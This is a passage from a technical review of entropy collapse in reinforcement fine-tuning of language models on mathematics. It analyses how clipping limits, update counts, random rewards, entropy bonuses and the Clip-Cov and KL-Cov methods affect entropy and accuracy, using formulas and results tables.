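The overall average is 0.003, so the bottom half must average about −0.146. The fall in entropy is thus a small difference between two large, opposing effects. The top 0.2% of tokens contribute about 0.006, twice the overall average, so the sum over all other tokens is negative. This helps explain why Clip-Cov and KL-Cov can change the whole entropy curve by restricting the updates of a few such tokens.

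### The effect of a single sampled token

The covariance formula requires an advantage for every possible token, including those the policy did not sample. GRPO does not provide these, as Wang and colleagues point out. They derive the effect of an update on one sampled token k instead:

$$\Delta H \approx -\alpha\Bigl(S_k - \sum_j \pi_j S_j\Bigr), \qquad S_k = \pi_k\,(H + \ln \pi_k)$$

In this formula, α is the learning rate times the advantage times the ratio of new to old probability. The score S_k is positive for tokens with a probability above e^(−H), the same threshold as before. Subtracting the average score accounts for the effect of a policy-gradient step on the other tokens' logits.

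For the two-token example, the formula gives these values:

| Sampled token | Chance of sampling it | Change in entropy if rewarded | If penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common (0.8) | 80% | −0.089 | +0.089 |
| Rare (0.2) | 20% | +0.355 | −0.355 |

The changes are for α = 1 and α = −1. Rewarding the rare token has four times the effect of rewarding the common one, but the policy samples it only a quarter as often, so the average change is zero. Wang and colleagues prove that this balance holds for any distribution when the rollouts are fresh. In a training batch, they measured an average about a thousand times smaller than the average of S_k. Entropy therefore changes on average only if advantages depend on which token the policy chose. This matches the covariance result.

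To test whether the score S_k predicts the direction of entropy change, the researchers trained models on only some of the tokens. In rollouts with a positive advantage, updates on tokens with positive scores lowered entropy, and updates on tokens with negative scores raised it. In rollouts with a negative advantage, the directions reversed. Removing only the positive-score tokens from positive-advantage rollouts made entropy grow out of control. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the updates and entropy responded as predicted.

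Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) reach the same formula in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. They call the signed change in entropy that it predicts for an update the update's entropy polarity, and found that it closely followed measured changes in entropy during training. A small share of the updates accounted for much of the total effect. They also argue that entropy is easier to lose than to regain because the policy samples high-probability tokens more often. This cannot be the full explanation, because the table shows that the larger effect of rare tokens cancels their lower frequency unless correctness favours either rare or high-probability tokens.

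In their experiments, training on only the entropy-raising updates preserved or increased entropy but gained less reward. Training on only the entropy-lowering updates gained reward quickly at first, but entropy dropped fast and the model explored less later on. The strongest entropy-raising updates often involved connecting words such as "and", "that" and "first". The strongest entropy-lowering updates often involved words such as "find", "product" and "final", which belong to standard solution steps or lead to the answer.

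Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, add up the estimated entropy changes over all tokens at each training step. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose entropy fell from about 0.25 nats to nearly zero, mostly within the first 50 steps. Over those steps, the entropy-lowering updates clearly outweighed the entropy-raising ones, and afterwards the net change approached zero. This timing agrees with the theory, but the exact size of the imbalance is less certain because their formula weights each token by (1 − π)² instead of the π in the policy-gradient derivation. In the two-token example, this gives weights of 0.04 for the common token and 0.64 for the rare one, instead of 0.8 and 0.2.

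### Tokens with positive advantage

Jin and colleagues attribute most of the collapse to tokens with positive advantages, which are the tokens of correct rollouts. They argue that because the policy samples mostly high-probability tokens, rewarding the sampled tokens concentrates the distribution and penalizing them spreads it out.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only one side of the updates:

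| Tokens used in training | Final entropy (nats) | Average accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| All (ordinary GRPO) | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| Advantage of zero or above | 0.015 | 42.3% |
| Advantage of zero or below | 0.884 | 42.7% |

Penalizing wrong answers without rewarding correct ones produced most of the accuracy gain over the initial 20.4%, while entropy more than doubled from 0.37 nats. This is good evidence that positive-advantage updates drive the entropy collapse under these settings.

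The explanation is less complete than the experiment because it leaves out the larger effect of each rare token, which balances the higher frequency of common ones. In the two-token example with the common token correct, plain policy gradient lowers entropy by 0.071η. Rewarding the common token contributes only 0.014η of this and penalizing the rare token contributes 0.057η, so most of the fall in this example comes from negative advantages.

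For any prompt, the probabilities of a correct and a wrong response add up to 1. In the simple theory, raising the probability of correct responses and lowering that of wrong ones therefore move the policy in the same direction on average. The large difference between 0.015 and 0.884 nats must come from something the theory omits, such as clipping, repeated updates on the same rollouts, noise from small groups or shared parameters.

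Clipping could help explain why rewarding correct answers lowers entropy. It mostly affects rare tokens, because a small absolute change in their probability is a large relative one. In correct rollouts, it stops their probability from rising further, which removes updates that would raise entropy, while in wrong rollouts it stops their probability from falling further, which removes updates that would lower entropy. Xu and colleagues found this pattern in a run with clip-higher, where tokens clipped at the upper limit tended to have a positive estimated effect on entropy and those clipped at the lower limit a negative one.

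### Whether the best policy must give only one response

Ma and colleagues make a stronger claim about the training objective itself. For a fixed prompt x, the expected reward is the total probability of all correct responses:

$$J = \sum_{y \in Y^+} \pi(y \mid x)$$

The paper's Proposition 4.1 states that, without an entropy bonus, any policy that maximizes the objective J gives all its probability to a single correct response. The paper uses this to argue that overconfidence is a structural consequence of RLVR.

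The proposition is false as stated. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions and the policy gives each a probability of 0.5. The policy's expected reward is 1, the maximum, yet its entropy over responses is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. With a hundred equally likely correct solutions, the entropy would be 4.6 nats at the same reward. The proof relies on a linear objective always having a maximum at a corner of the set of possible distributions, where one response has probability 1. This shows that such a maximum exists but does not rule out others. According to the detailed proof in the paper's appendix, any distribution over correct responses is optimal.

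Collapse onto one response is therefore allowed by the objective but not required. Whether it happens depends on the route that training takes. Consider a prompt with three possible responses: A and B are correct and start at 60% and 20%, while C is wrong and starts at 20%. Applying the two training rules in very small steps until accuracy reaches 99% gives different policies:

| Policy | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | Entropy (nats) |
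|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.95 |
| Natural policy gradient, 99% accuracy | 74% | 25% | 1% | 0.61 |
| Plain policy gradient, 99% accuracy | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.35 |

A and B always have the same advantage. Natural policy gradient raises their logits equally, so A stays three times as likely as B, and entropy falls only because the wrong response disappears. Plain policy gradient multiplies the advantage by the probability, so A's logit rises more than B's at every step. With unlimited training, A's probability would approach 100%, even though B is also correct. For a single prompt, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how fast this happens but not the path the probabilities follow. The collapse in Proposition 4.1 can therefore result from the training rule, even though the objective rewards A and B equally.

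A policy that gives the same correct response every time is not overconfident either, since the answer is right. Ma and colleagues argue that collapse leads to overconfidence because a policy that is nearly certain on a training problem will also be nearly certain on slightly different problems, where the same response may be wrong. This is plausible, but their continuity argument does not establish how different a problem can be before the certainty disappears.

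A simpler argument reaches the same conclusion without Proposition 4.1. Suppose the model cannot tell a set of problems apart, and answer A is right for 80% of them and answer B for the other 20%. If it gives A with probability p and B otherwise, its expected reward is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.6p. The only optimum here is p = 1. A policy that matched these frequencies, with p = 0.8, would earn only 0.68. The policy that always answers A earns 0.8, and all its samples agree even though A is wrong for 20% of the problems.

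## Experiments with clipping, sample reuse and training data

The covariance theorem describes unclipped updates on fresh rollouts, but most training runs clip updates and reuse rollouts. Researchers have measured how much the clipping limits, the number of updates per batch and the choice of training problems each affect entropy by varying one factor at a time.

### The clipped objective

GRPO takes its clipping rule from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm. For each token in a rollout, training maximizes

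$$\min\bigl(r A,\ \text{clip}(r,\ 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\ 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\bigr)$$

Here A is the advantage and r is the probability ratio relative to the policy that generated the rollout. Setting both values of ε to 0.2 gives the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2.

If A is 1, the expression equals r until r reaches 1.2, and then stays at 1.2. Above 1.2 its slope is zero, so the token stops contributing to the update. If A is −1, the token stops contributing once r falls below 0.8. Each limit applies in only one direction. A rewarded token whose ratio has dropped to 0.5 still gets its full update, because the minimum of 0.5 and 0.8 is 0.5.

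Because the limits are relative, they leave very different room for rare and common tokens:

| Starting probability | Upper limit at 1.2 | Upper limit at 1.28 | Lower limit at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 | 0.008 |
| 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.384 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | none (1.08) | none (1.152) | 0.72 |

With an upper clipping limit of 1.2, a rewarded token that starts a round of training at a probability of 0.01 stops being reinforced once it reaches 0.012. A token at 0.9 cannot reach this limit, because its probability would have to exceed 1. A rare token that reached the limit in every round would need 22 rounds to grow from 0.01 to more than 0.5, or 16 rounds with an upper limit of 1.28. Updates to other tokens can still move a token's probability past the limits, because all tokens share the model's parameters.

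The lower limit also affects rare tokens more. Reducing a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.008 requires lowering its logit by 0.23, while reducing it from 0.9 to 0.72 requires lowering the logit by 1.25. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* found that clipping mostly affected low-probability tokens in the first ten steps of a GRPO run.

### Clip-higher in DAPO

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed raising the upper clipping limit to 1.28 and leaving the lower one at 0.8. They had trained Qwen2.5-32B with ordinary GRPO and seen entropy fall quickly, until the rollouts in some groups were nearly identical. The tokens that reached the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. They made 16 updates per batch of 8,192 rollouts, so clipping could occur often.

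With clip-higher, entropy stayed higher and responses were more varied. In later runs, accuracy improved as entropy slowly rose, although very high entropy often came with gibberish and repetition. Yu and colleagues kept the lower clipping limit unchanged because they expected that loosening it would push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero.

The accuracy results give clip-higher only a small part of the credit. Yu and colleagues added their techniques one after another and measured accuracy on AIME 2024 each time:

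| Training method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30% |
| + ignoring responses cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + clip-higher | 38% |
| + gradual penalty for overlong responses | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + replacing prompts whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong | 50% |

Clip-higher added 2 of the 20 points, equivalent to less than one question out of 30. Adding the changes in a different order might have given it a larger or smaller share. The evidence that it preserves entropy is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy.

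### Changing each limit

Jin and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B to test four alternatives to the usual clipping limits. The allowed ratios are clearer than the names, which are easy to misread ("Clip-Lower" loosens the lower limit and "Clip-Tighter" tightens it). Pass@64 is the share of questions that at least one of 64 responses answers correctly.

| Allowed ratio | Final entropy (nats) | Average accuracy, mathematics | Pass@64, mathematics | Pass@64, programming and instructions |
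|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 20.4% | 68.3% | 55.3% |
| 0.80 to 1.20 (default) | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.80 to 1.28 (clip-higher) | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 49.3% |
| 0.72 to 1.20 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% | 49.4% |
| 0.88 to 1.20 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% | 51.8% |
| No limits | 0.067 | 44.9% | 72.0% | 52.7% |

Raising the upper limit by 0.08 made final entropy 30 times as high and brought it above its starting value. Moving the lower limit by the same amount had much less effect, but, as the theory predicts, loosening it lowered entropy and tightening it raised entropy. Removing both limits, which combines two opposing changes, left final entropy between its values under the default limits and clip-higher.

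Accuracy changed little, and with clip-higher it was slightly lower than with the default limits. Clip-higher's gain in pass@64 came from MATH500, AMC 2023 and Minerva Math. On each of the two AIME sets, the model solved one question fewer than with the default limits. In programming and instruction following, clip-higher had the lowest average pass@64 in the table. The accuracy figures come from each run's best checkpoint, while the entropy figures come from the end of the run, so the two may describe different stages of training.

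Repeated runs give better evidence about pass@k. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times under each of three settings and averaged the results over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Allowed ratio | Pass@32 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 53.5% ± 2.7 | 38.0% ± 1.0 |
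| 0.8 upwards, no upper limit | 58.5% ± 2.6 | 38.2% ± 3.1 |
| Up to 1.2, no lower limit | 50.2% ± 4.7 | 35.6% ± 1.8 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations between runs. Removing the upper limit raised pass@32 by 5 points, a little more than two standard errors, and left average accuracy almost unchanged. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where pass@32 rose from 26.3% to 38.2%.

Park and colleagues also tried 15 combinations of clipping limits on a smaller model. Entropy was strongly associated with pass@32 but had no clear relationship with average accuracy. Clipping limits can be used to adjust entropy, but tightening the lower limit from 0.85 to 0.9 was enough to make entropy grow out of control at every upper limit they tried.

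Removing clipping, which is meant to keep training stable, does not always reduce accuracy. In *It's Not You, It's Clipping* (2025), Qwen2-Math-1.5B reached 78.4% on GSM8K without clipping and 70.3% with it, while for two small Qwen2.5 models, accuracy was higher without clipping in some comparisons and lower in others. In other settings, removing clipping can make training unstable. When Chen and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B on random rewards without clipping, its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, then dropped sharply around step 150 as the updates became extremely large.

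### Several updates from one batch

Generating rollouts is slow, so developers often make several updates from each batch. Jin and colleagues divided every batch into one, two or four parts and made one update per part. Each rollout entered only one update, but after the first update the remaining rollouts came from a slightly outdated policy. With the usual limits, the results were:

| Updates per batch | Final entropy (nats) | Average accuracy, mathematics | Pass@64, mathematics |
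|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| 2 | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |

More updates per batch raised the reward on training problems but added less than one point of accuracy on test problems, and pass@64 fell. Jin and colleagues suggest overfitting as the reason. The run with one update per batch ended with less than a quarter of the entropy of the clip-higher run but had a slightly higher pass@64, so pass@64 does not depend on entropy alone.

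Extra updates amplify whichever change in entropy the training rule already produces, partly because the policy takes more steps and partly because clipping has more chances to act. Under clip-higher, entropy rose, and more updates made it rise faster.

On the first update from a batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping should have no effect, but small numerical differences between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them can still trigger it. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) therefore disabled clipping in one experiment. The model, trained on rewards for the format and length of its responses, still improved considerably.

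### Fewer and more similar problems

Jin and colleagues also trained on smaller subsets of the roughly 17,000 problems, with one update per batch. They grouped the problems into 1,000 clusters by similarity and kept only the largest clusters. For comparison, they drew random subsets of the same sizes, which should be more varied.

| Problems | Entropy, clustered (nats) | Entropy, random (nats) | Accuracy, clustered | Accuracy, random |
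|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,001 | 0.114 | 0.118 | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| 5,031 | 0.107 | 0.100 | 43.1% | 43.3% |
| 2,538 | 0.087 | 0.104 | 43.3% | 43.2% |
| 1,246 | 0.086 | 0.090 | 44.0% | 44.1% |
| 616 | 0.024 | 0.029 | 45.1% | 41.2% |

With the full set of 17,000 problems, entropy ended at 0.118 nats and accuracy at 44.1%. The clustered subset of 616 problems gave slightly higher accuracy, but the random subset of the same size was almost 3 points below the full set. Whether about 600 problems are enough therefore depends on which ones are used. Pass@64 fell from 74.4% to 69.6% with the clustered subset and to 71.8% with the random one.

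At four of the five sizes, the clustered subset led to lower entropy than the random one, which supports the view that less varied data speeds up the collapse, but the differences were small. Entropy fell most between 1,246 and 616 problems in both kinds of subset, so the size of the set mattered more than its variety. Repetition could explain this, because if the runs were equally long, the model saw each of the 616 problems more than 25 times as often as it did when trained on the full set.

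### Coin-toss rewards isolate the effect of clipping

With true rewards, clipping and learning both change entropy. Assigning rewards by coin toss separates their effects, because the covariance is zero on average and any drift in entropy must have another cause, such as the clipping limits. When a rare token is rewarded and penalized equally often, the upper limit blocks some increases in its probability, which lowers entropy, and the lower limit blocks some decreases, which raises it.

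Park and colleagues proved that this holds to first order when one token has most of the probability, which is common in language models. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training. They also trained a model from random weights, which gives nearly flat token distributions. Its entropy changed by less than 0.0001 nats, even with clipping limits of 0.98 and 1.02. The effect therefore depends on what a model learned in pretraining as well as on the clipping rule.

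Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with rewards decided by coin toss. Entropy fell with clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2, where the upper limit had the stronger effect, and rose when they removed the upper limit. Entropy also fell in small Llama and OLMo models under symmetric limits, and in Qwen when they drew the rewards from other random distributions.

The upper limit may have a stronger effect partly because it is closer in relative terms. A rare token's logit has to rise by only about 0.18 to reach a ratio of 1.2, but fall by about 0.23 to reach 0.8. Updates are also proportional to the ratio, so cancelling one at 1.2 removes more than cancelling one at 0.8.

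The most direct test used true rewards. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for one update, copied the model and the state of its optimizer, and made the next update four times: without limits, with each limit alone and with both. They then measured entropy on the same text and averaged the results over 18 comparisons:

| Limit switched on | Effect without the other limit (nats) | Effect with the other limit (nats) |
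|---|---|---|
| Lower | +0.00054 | +0.00064 |
| Upper | −0.00157 | −0.00148 |

Together, the two limits lowered entropy by 0.00094 nats in a single update. This is good evidence that clipping caused the drop, because nothing else differed. The drop is small, but a training run can contain thousands of updates.

Chen and colleagues found that random rewards lowered entropy with clipping and raised it without it, which agrees with this account. They attribute the rise to a second-order effect that the covariance formula omits. For a policy with two choices, random updates raise entropy on average if the more likely choice has a probability above about 0.82, and lower it otherwise.

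In these runs, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, but it could still have had a large effect on entropy. Cui and colleagues found that a similarly small share of tokens can outweigh the net contribution of all the others.

### Accuracy gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that random rewards also improved the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, by 21.4 percentage points compared with 29.1 for true rewards. The paper attributes this gain to clipping, which can amplify habits from pretraining. One such habit, reasoning in program code without running it, rose in frequency from 65% to over 90%. Llama3 and OLMo2 models often gained nothing from random rewards.

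The October 2026 review *Checking the Checkers* describes two rival explanations, one of which is that the model had already seen the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that random rewards help the model retrieve memorized answers, partly because clipping favours high-probability tokens.

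Chen and colleagues offer the other explanation, that wrongly assigned rewards do less damage to strong models. They define the damage as the advantage that correct rollouts lose compared with what true rewards would give them. When n of 16 rollouts are correct, the average damage is n(16 − n)/16, which is 4 for 8 correct rollouts and 1.75 for 14, but also 1.75 for only 2. The average damage always equals the entire advantage that true rewards would have given, so the average push towards correct answers is zero for strong and weak models alike. Less damage may explain why strong models train more smoothly, but not why they improve.

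Newer experiments suggest that all three explanations are incomplete. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on identical rollouts with identical random rewards. Depending on which checkpoint had produced the rollouts, the earlier checkpoint gained an average of 0.6 or 2.9 percentage points, and the later one gained 4.5 or 13.7. The number of rewarded mistakes was the same for both, and the problems were synthetic, so neither Chen and colleagues' explanation nor memorized test questions can fully account for the difference.

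In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%.

Entropy fell under symmetric clipping in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, so this fall cannot by itself explain accuracy gains that only some models show.

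### How much of the entropy loss comes from clipping

When a model trains on checked answers, part of its entropy loss comes from the update rule rather than from learning which answers are correct. In Jin and colleagues' runs, entropy fell by 0.35 nats with the usual clipping limits and by 0.30 without them, so clipping accounted for roughly a seventh of the loss. The estimate comes from one run per setting, and the share may be larger in systems that make more updates per batch.

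True rewards also lower entropy independently of clipping. Jin and colleagues saw entropy fall from 0.37 to 0.118 nats with one update per batch, where clipping should have no effect. Park and colleagues found that training without an upper clipping limit raised entropy under random rewards but lowered it under true ones, although they used models of different sizes for the two tests.

Learning still lowers entropy under clip-higher, but clip-higher lets through more of the updates that raise entropy, and these can outweigh the decrease. The model's accuracy still more than doubled, as it did in the run with the entropy bonus. The same clipping rule applies when the reward comes from the model's own certainty, so a fair comparison with label-based training requires the same ratio limits and number of updates per batch in both runs.

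## Experiments with entropy bonuses, covariance-based clipping and token reweighting

Changing the clipping limits controls entropy only indirectly. Researchers have also added an entropy bonus to the training objective, restricted updates from the few tokens with the largest estimated effect on entropy, and reweighted the updates from individual tokens. Each approach can keep entropy well above zero, but the accuracy gains are less consistent, and the methods rank differently from model to model.

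### Fixed entropy bonuses

Training with an entropy bonus maximizes

$$J + \alpha H$$

where J is the usual objective, H is policy entropy and α is a coefficient that sets the size of the bonus. The reward usually lowers entropy and the bonus raises it, so the outcome depends on α. Three groups tried fixed values:

- In the runs of Cui and colleagues, 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, 0.005 kept entropy stable and 0.01 made it explode.
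- In the runs of Jin and colleagues, 0.001 eased the collapse, and 0.002 made entropy rise continuously late in training.
- He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, saw entropy fall towards zero with 0.0001. With 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, it eventually rose sharply and the model broke down, sooner for larger values.

An entropy bonus coefficient of 0.001 did almost nothing in one study, helped in another and ruined the model in a third. The training problems alone can change the coefficient's effect. He et al. used 0.001 on two sets of maths problems with all other settings unchanged, and entropy fell steadily on one set and rose steadily on the other.

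When α is too small, the reward's effect on entropy outweighs that of the bonus. The runaway growth at larger values comes from the size of the vocabulary. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens gives one of them a probability of 99%. If the remaining 1% goes to a single alternative, entropy is 0.056 nats. If the model spreads it evenly over all the other tokens, entropy is 0.175 nats, about three times as high, although almost none of these tokens makes sense in context. The model therefore gets a larger bonus for spreading probability over nonsensical tokens than for giving it to one plausible alternative.

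*Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) states this in general form. At most 1/δ tokens can have a probability above δ, so in a vocabulary of V tokens, at least V − 1/δ have a probability of δ or less. For each of these, the slope of entropy with respect to the token's probability has a magnitude of at least |1 + ln δ|. With V = 150,000 and δ = 0.0001, at least 140,000 tokens have a slope of 8.2 or more, compared with a magnitude of 0.9 for a token with a probability of 0.9.

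Unlikely tokens also gain faster as they become more likely, because the bonus pushes a token's logit by −απ(ln π + H). At an entropy of 0.3 nats, this push is 0.0009α for a token with a probability of 0.0001, but 0.043α for one with a probability of 0.01. In an example from the paper with a coefficient of 0.05, the policy degraded into a uniform distribution.

Long responses make the problem worse. If each token has a 1% chance of being nonsensical, 63% of 100-token responses contain at least one such token, as do nearly all 1,000-token responses. A bonus that works in short tasks can therefore fail in long reasoning. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) argues that, for whole responses too, entropy can rise because the model spreads its probability over invalid outputs, so higher entropy does not necessarily mean better exploration.

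Cui and colleagues conclude that plain entropy bonuses do not solve the problem, whereas Jin and colleagues slowed entropy collapse with them. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups measured different things. Cui and colleagues kept entropy stable with a bonus coefficient of 0.005, but accuracy was no better than with their other baselines. Jin and colleagues used fixed bonuses mainly to study how entropy relates to response diversity and confidence, and the only bonus in their main accuracy comparison is adaptive.

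The groups still disagree about whether a coefficient of 0.001 has a visible effect on entropy. Jin and colleagues started from a model specialized in mathematics, sampled 16 rollouts per prompt and used a peak learning rate of one millionth. Cui and colleagues used general base models, eight rollouts per prompt and half that learning rate in their main runs. Any of these differences, or the difference in training problems, could explain the disagreement.

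An older way to preserve entropy is to penalize the policy for moving away from a reference model. Cui et al. found that this penalty kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy. When He et al. applied it with a weight of 0.001 in the second stage of a training run, it pulled the policy strongly back towards the reference model, and accuracy on AIME 2024 hardly improved.

### A bonus that switches on and off

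He and colleagues replaced the fixed coefficient with one that depends on the current entropy e_k at training step k:

$$\alpha_k = \begin{cases} c_k & \text{if } e_k \le \text{target} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad c_{k+1} = \begin{cases} c_k + \Delta & \text{if } e_k < \text{target} \\ c_k - \Delta & \text{if } e_k > \text{target} \end{cases}$$

They set the target to 0.2 nats and Δ to 0.005, and started c at zero. As an illustration, six steps could go like this:

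| Step | Entropy (nats) | c at this step | Bonus coefficient α | c at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.015 |

The update rule on its own would make c negative after step 0, and a negative coefficient would later push entropy down. He and colleagues require α to be at least zero, so the example does not let c fall below zero. The bonus coefficient soon reaches 0.010, a value that made entropy explode when the coefficient was fixed, but here the bonus applies only while entropy is at or below the target.

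With this rule, the entropy of Skywork-OR1-Math-7B mostly stayed above 0.2 nats, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose steadily. To test the adaptive bonus directly, He and colleagues added it to a setup with four updates per batch, in which entropy had collapsed. The bonus prevented the collapse and improved test accuracy, but entropy remained unstable. They suspect that the bonus raised the probability of many unintended tokens, and advise against using it with so many updates.

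Making only one update per batch may provide much of the same benefit as the entropy bonus. A run with one update and no entropy control reached 69.2% on AIME 2024 and 53.3% on AIME 2025. Skywork-OR1-7B, the released model trained with the full recipe, scored 70.2% and 54.6%. The comparison is loose because the recipes differ in other ways too, but it makes a large benefit from the bonus unlikely.

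Jin and colleagues used this adaptive rule in the run that kept entropy near its starting level of 0.37 nats. With a lower target of 0.2 nats, average accuracy in mathematics was 2.3 points lower, at 43.1%. Researchers who use the rule therefore have to choose a target instead of a coefficient.

Two newer methods try to make that choice less arbitrary. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* proposes Adaptive Entropy Regularization (AER), which varies the bonus with problem difficulty and sets a moderate entropy target below the initial level. *Demystifying Entropy Control in LLM RL Training* argues that whether to raise or lower entropy depends on how far the distributions of correct and wrong samples differ, so its coefficient switches between the two during training. It reports pass@k gains of 6.7% on AIME 2024 and 17.5% on puzzles over ordinary reinforcement learning.

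Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the distribution that tokens are drawn from, also increases entropy at the start. In He and colleagues' experiments, a temperature of 0.6 led to very low entropy, either immediately or within about 100 steps, and learning later stagnated. At 1.0, accuracy was lower at first but eventually improved more. Entropy still declined eventually, so the higher temperature delayed the collapse without removing its cause. Their direct comparison kept the adaptive bonus active, so it does not isolate the effect of temperature on entropy.

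### How Clip-Cov and KL-Cov select tokens

Instead of adding a bonus, Cui and colleagues restrict the tokens that seem to contribute most to the fall in entropy. Each of the N sampled tokens in a batch receives a covariance score:

$$\text{Cov}(y_i) = \Bigl(\ln\pi(y_i) - \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_j \ln\pi(y_j)\Bigr)\Bigl(A(y_i) - \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_j A(y_j)\Bigr)$$

The average of these scores estimates the covariance that drives entropy down in the theory. Clip-Cov then works as follows:

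1. Collect all tokens with a score between 1 and 5, several hundred times the average.
2. Choose some of them at random, up to 0.02% of all tokens in the batch.
3. Set the gradients of the chosen tokens to zero, so that they do not contribute to the update.

KL-Cov keeps the gradients but adds a penalty:

1. Rank all tokens by score.
2. Choose the top 0.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model, or the top 0.02% for the 32-billion one.
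3. Penalize the chosen tokens for moving away from the policy that generated the rollouts. The penalty is a KL divergence with a weight of 1.

In a batch of one million tokens, Clip-Cov would remove at most 200, and KL-Cov would penalize 2,000 or 200. Both methods still changed the entropy curve completely. Removing more tokens or increasing the penalty raised entropy further, and KL-Cov's curves were steadier than Clip-Cov's. Once entropy under GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov stayed more than ten times as high.

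KL-Cov's penalty has no gradient until the policy has changed, so it takes effect only from the second of the eight updates per batch. Its formula also omits the usual limits on the probability ratio. Removing these limits raised final entropy in Jin and colleagues' clipping experiments, so part of KL-Cov's effect may come from this omission.

A worked example shows which tokens have high scores. Assume that two of eight rollouts are correct, with advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, that all rollouts are equally long, and that the average log-probability is −0.3:

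| Token's probability | Rollout | Covariance score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Correct | +0.50 |
| 0.01 | Correct | −7.45 |
| 0.99 | Wrong | −0.17 |
| 0.01 | Wrong | +2.50 |

Only the rare token in a wrong answer falls within Clip-Cov's range of 1 to 5. A fully certain token in a correct answer would score only 0.80, even if just one rollout in eight were correct. Under these assumptions, Clip-Cov mostly protects rare tokens in wrong answers from suppression, although accounts of these methods often emphasize confident tokens in correct answers. Tightening the lower clipping limit has a similar effect.

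*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) reports measurements that fit this arithmetic. In failed responses from trained models, roughly the top 1% of tokens accounted for 70% to 93% of the positive covariance, depending on the model and training method. In successful responses, the share was at most 13%. These figures exclude GTPO, one of the six methods tested, because tied scores caused more than half of the tokens in its failed responses to be selected. The cutoffs differ between failed and successful responses, so the shares measure how concentrated the covariance is, not its total amount.

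The score is also a rough estimate of a token's effect on entropy, because it compares each token with the batch average instead of with the other options at the same position. If ten tokens are equally likely at one position, rewarding or penalizing any of them has no first-order effect on entropy. But each has a log-probability of −2.3, so in a wrong rollout its score would be (−2.3 + 0.3) × (−0.58) = 1.16, high enough for Clip-Cov to select it.

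*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* measured the resulting error in three models. The rank correlation between the batch-based score and the actual entropy change of tokens was between 0.04 and 0.08, compared with 0.61 to 0.72 for an estimate that included the entropy at each position. The error comes from the batch-based score, not the theorem. When Yu and colleagues calculated the covariance over the full vocabulary at each position, it predicted the direction of entropy change in 42 of 44 comparisons between successive checkpoints.

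### Accuracy with Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and tested them on seven benchmarks. The averages they report do not equal the simple means of the seven scores in their results, so the table gives both:

| Method | 7B, reported | 7B, simple mean | 32B, reported | 32B, simple mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 39.1% | 45.8% | 45.2% |
| Clip-higher | 38.8% | 39.8% | 47.2% | 46.5% |
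| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 41.7% | 50.3% | 50.6% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 41.1% | 52.2% | 51.6% |

KL-Cov outscores GRPO by 2.0 points on the smaller model and 6.4 points on the larger one with either set of averages. At 7B, Clip-Cov's lead over GRPO depends on which set is used, and Clip-Cov scores higher than KL-Cov by the simple mean.

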